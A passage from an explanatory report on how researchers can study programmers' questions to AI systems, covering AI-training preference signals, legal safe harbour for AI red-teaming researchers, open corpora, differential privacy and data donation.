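The second line allows every crawler, and the third disallows AI training on the pages. A web archive could copy the forum without going against its operators' wishes. The group aimed to finish by August 2025 but missed that date, partly because its members disagreed about how to define uses such as search when search engines also provide AI-generated answers.

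Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a separate standard backed by Reddit and other publishers, reached version 1.0 in December 2025. Site owners use it to publish machine-readable terms, including a price for training. The terms can vary by type of user, such as commercial or educational, so a site could charge AI companies and give universities free access. Publishers may not choose to exempt universities, because the standard's main purpose is to get publishers paid.

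Creative Commons proposed its own signals in June 2025. They would let whoever manages a collection ask AI developers for credit, a contribution to the people who made it, a contribution to the wider commons, or openness about the resulting model. Some contributors disliked the proposal because it had no signal for refusing AI training. For Stack Overflow's posts, the request for openness would be the most useful to auditors, but it is only a request.

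Like robots.txt, all three depend on crawler operators to comply voluntarily. Even an archive that follows a site's preference may then let an AI company download its copy of the site. For the preference to carry over, the archive would have to store it with each page and pass it on, and the company would have to obey it.

### Protection from lawsuits and bans

Researchers who test AI models can lose their accounts or be sued, because companies' terms often forbid the prompts that such tests need. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and report flaws responsibly. They also asked companies to promise not to suspend these researchers' accounts, with an independent body such as a university helping to decide who qualifies.

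Companies have only partly adopted protections for people who test their AI systems. Several already protected people who reported security flaws, but generally not people who studied biased or harmful answers. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting software flaws, published a standard promise to protect people doing AI research, which its customers can adopt. The promise covers researchers only if the company whose system they test has adopted it.

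American lawmakers have done less. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from the law on digital locks. It considered the main obstacles to be account bans and companies' terms of service, which an exemption wouldn't remove.

These promises protect people who question a model, but not people who copy forum posts. The closest thing the latter have to a safe harbour is the Commission's decision on scraping X, which applies only to very large platforms and to research on risks in the EU. Companies worry, with some reason, that people who misuse a model will claim to be researchers. Independent vetting addresses that worry, but it has been slow under Article 40.

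### Open corpora

Openly licensed collections avoid most of these disputes because researchers don't need the platform's permission. The Common Pile, the 8-terabyte collection described earlier, includes Stack Exchange posts. Its creators took them from a December 2024 copy made by volunteers and filled gaps from the last official release on the Internet Archive.

Auditors can search all of an openly licensed corpus such as the Common Pile, as they can with OLMo's training data, but this helps only with models trained on that corpus, which don't include the strongest ones. The Common Pile also lacks Reddit posts, because they have no open licence. People sometimes attach open licences to text they don't own, so the corpus's creators have to check sources by hand.

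### Learning from private chats

No corpus contains the questions that programmers now ask in private. Burnat and Davidson propose that companies let outsiders study internal data through secure enclaves, controlled systems where researchers can analyze the records but can't take them away. They also suggest differential privacy, which adds random noise to each result so nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data.

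Suppose an AI company counts how many users received a certain piece of unsafe advice. Each user can change the count by at most one, so the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 0.5, the typical error is about 3. If the true count is 1,000, the published count will be within 10 of it more than 99% of the time, but a true count of 2 would be too small to distinguish from the noise.

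Each question researchers ask weakens the protection, so all their questions have to share a fixed total ε. If they ask 100 questions with a combined ε of 0.5, each question gets 0.005, and the typical error rises to about 283. The method therefore suits a few questions about common failures. It also can't show whether the company counted honestly, so an outsider should run the analysis in the enclave.

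Regulators can force a company to share its logs. Under another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, Google must give anonymized search data to competitors, including AI chatbots with search functions. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026) dates the final decision to 16 July 2026. Researchers don't get the same right, but the requirement undermines the argument that logs are always too private to share.

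The Commission first considered releasing only searches that enough people had made, then moved to rules based on a search's length and the names or other entities in it. Wolters Kluwer's *Rolling with the Punches* considers the change an improvement that still leaves weaknesses. The choice matters a lot for technical questions because a frequency rule would remove the rare error messages that researchers would most like to see.

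Users can also donate their own data. Mimizuka and colleagues mention earlier work that collected Facebook data from volunteers, and free tools that make donating easier. A programmer could download a chat history, delete anything sensitive and give the rest to a university. The AI company doesn't have to agree, and the chats can come from current models.

Donors' deletions distort the sample, though. Suppose 10% of programmers' chats contain their employer's code, and donors withhold 80% of those. Such chats would then make up only 2.2% of the donated ones, so a study would underestimate their share by more than a factor of four. Donors can also reveal other people's private information, since chats often mention colleagues and relatives who never agreed to the donation.

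### Who bears the cost

Research copies raise the same conflict over deleted posts as the Wayback Machine's copies of Reddit. A reasonable compromise is to keep deleted posts in a secure system and publish only totals, except for posts by public figures or companies.

Platforms also fear that AI companies will use research access to get training data. They have some reason to, since a chatbot training set was made from the volunteers' copy of Stack Exchange. Article 40 limits researchers to studying systemic risks, and secure systems make leaks less likely, but both safeguards make studies harder to repeat. Stack Exchange posts need less protection because their contributors chose a licence that allows copying.

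Platforms would probably lose little income by giving researchers free access. If all 49 applicants for vetted access had paid X's $5,000 a month, the total would have been under $3 million a year, and most universities couldn't have paid the fee. Reddit alone earns many times that total from licensing its data. A leak to AI companies would cost platforms far more than free access for researchers, so it makes sense for platforms to control what people do with the data but not to charge researchers commercial prices.

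A right to copy public posts doesn't help with questions that nobody posted, which is the harder problem. Logs and donated chats could show researchers what programmers ask now, but other programmers still couldn't read the answers or correct them.

| Loss | Remedies that help | What they leave unsolved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flow: programmers no longer post their questions publicly | Secure access to logs and donated chats, for research only | The public still gets no answers or corrections. Rights to public data, preference signals and open corpora do nothing here |
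| Access: posts exist but are hard to copy | Article 40 for Reddit; signals that admit archives; protection for scraping; open corpora | Article 40 doesn't cover Stack Overflow, and sites can still refuse archives |
| Trust: readers can't tell whether a person wrote the text | Research data that keeps AI labels; dated corpora from before ChatGPT | AI text that nobody labelled |
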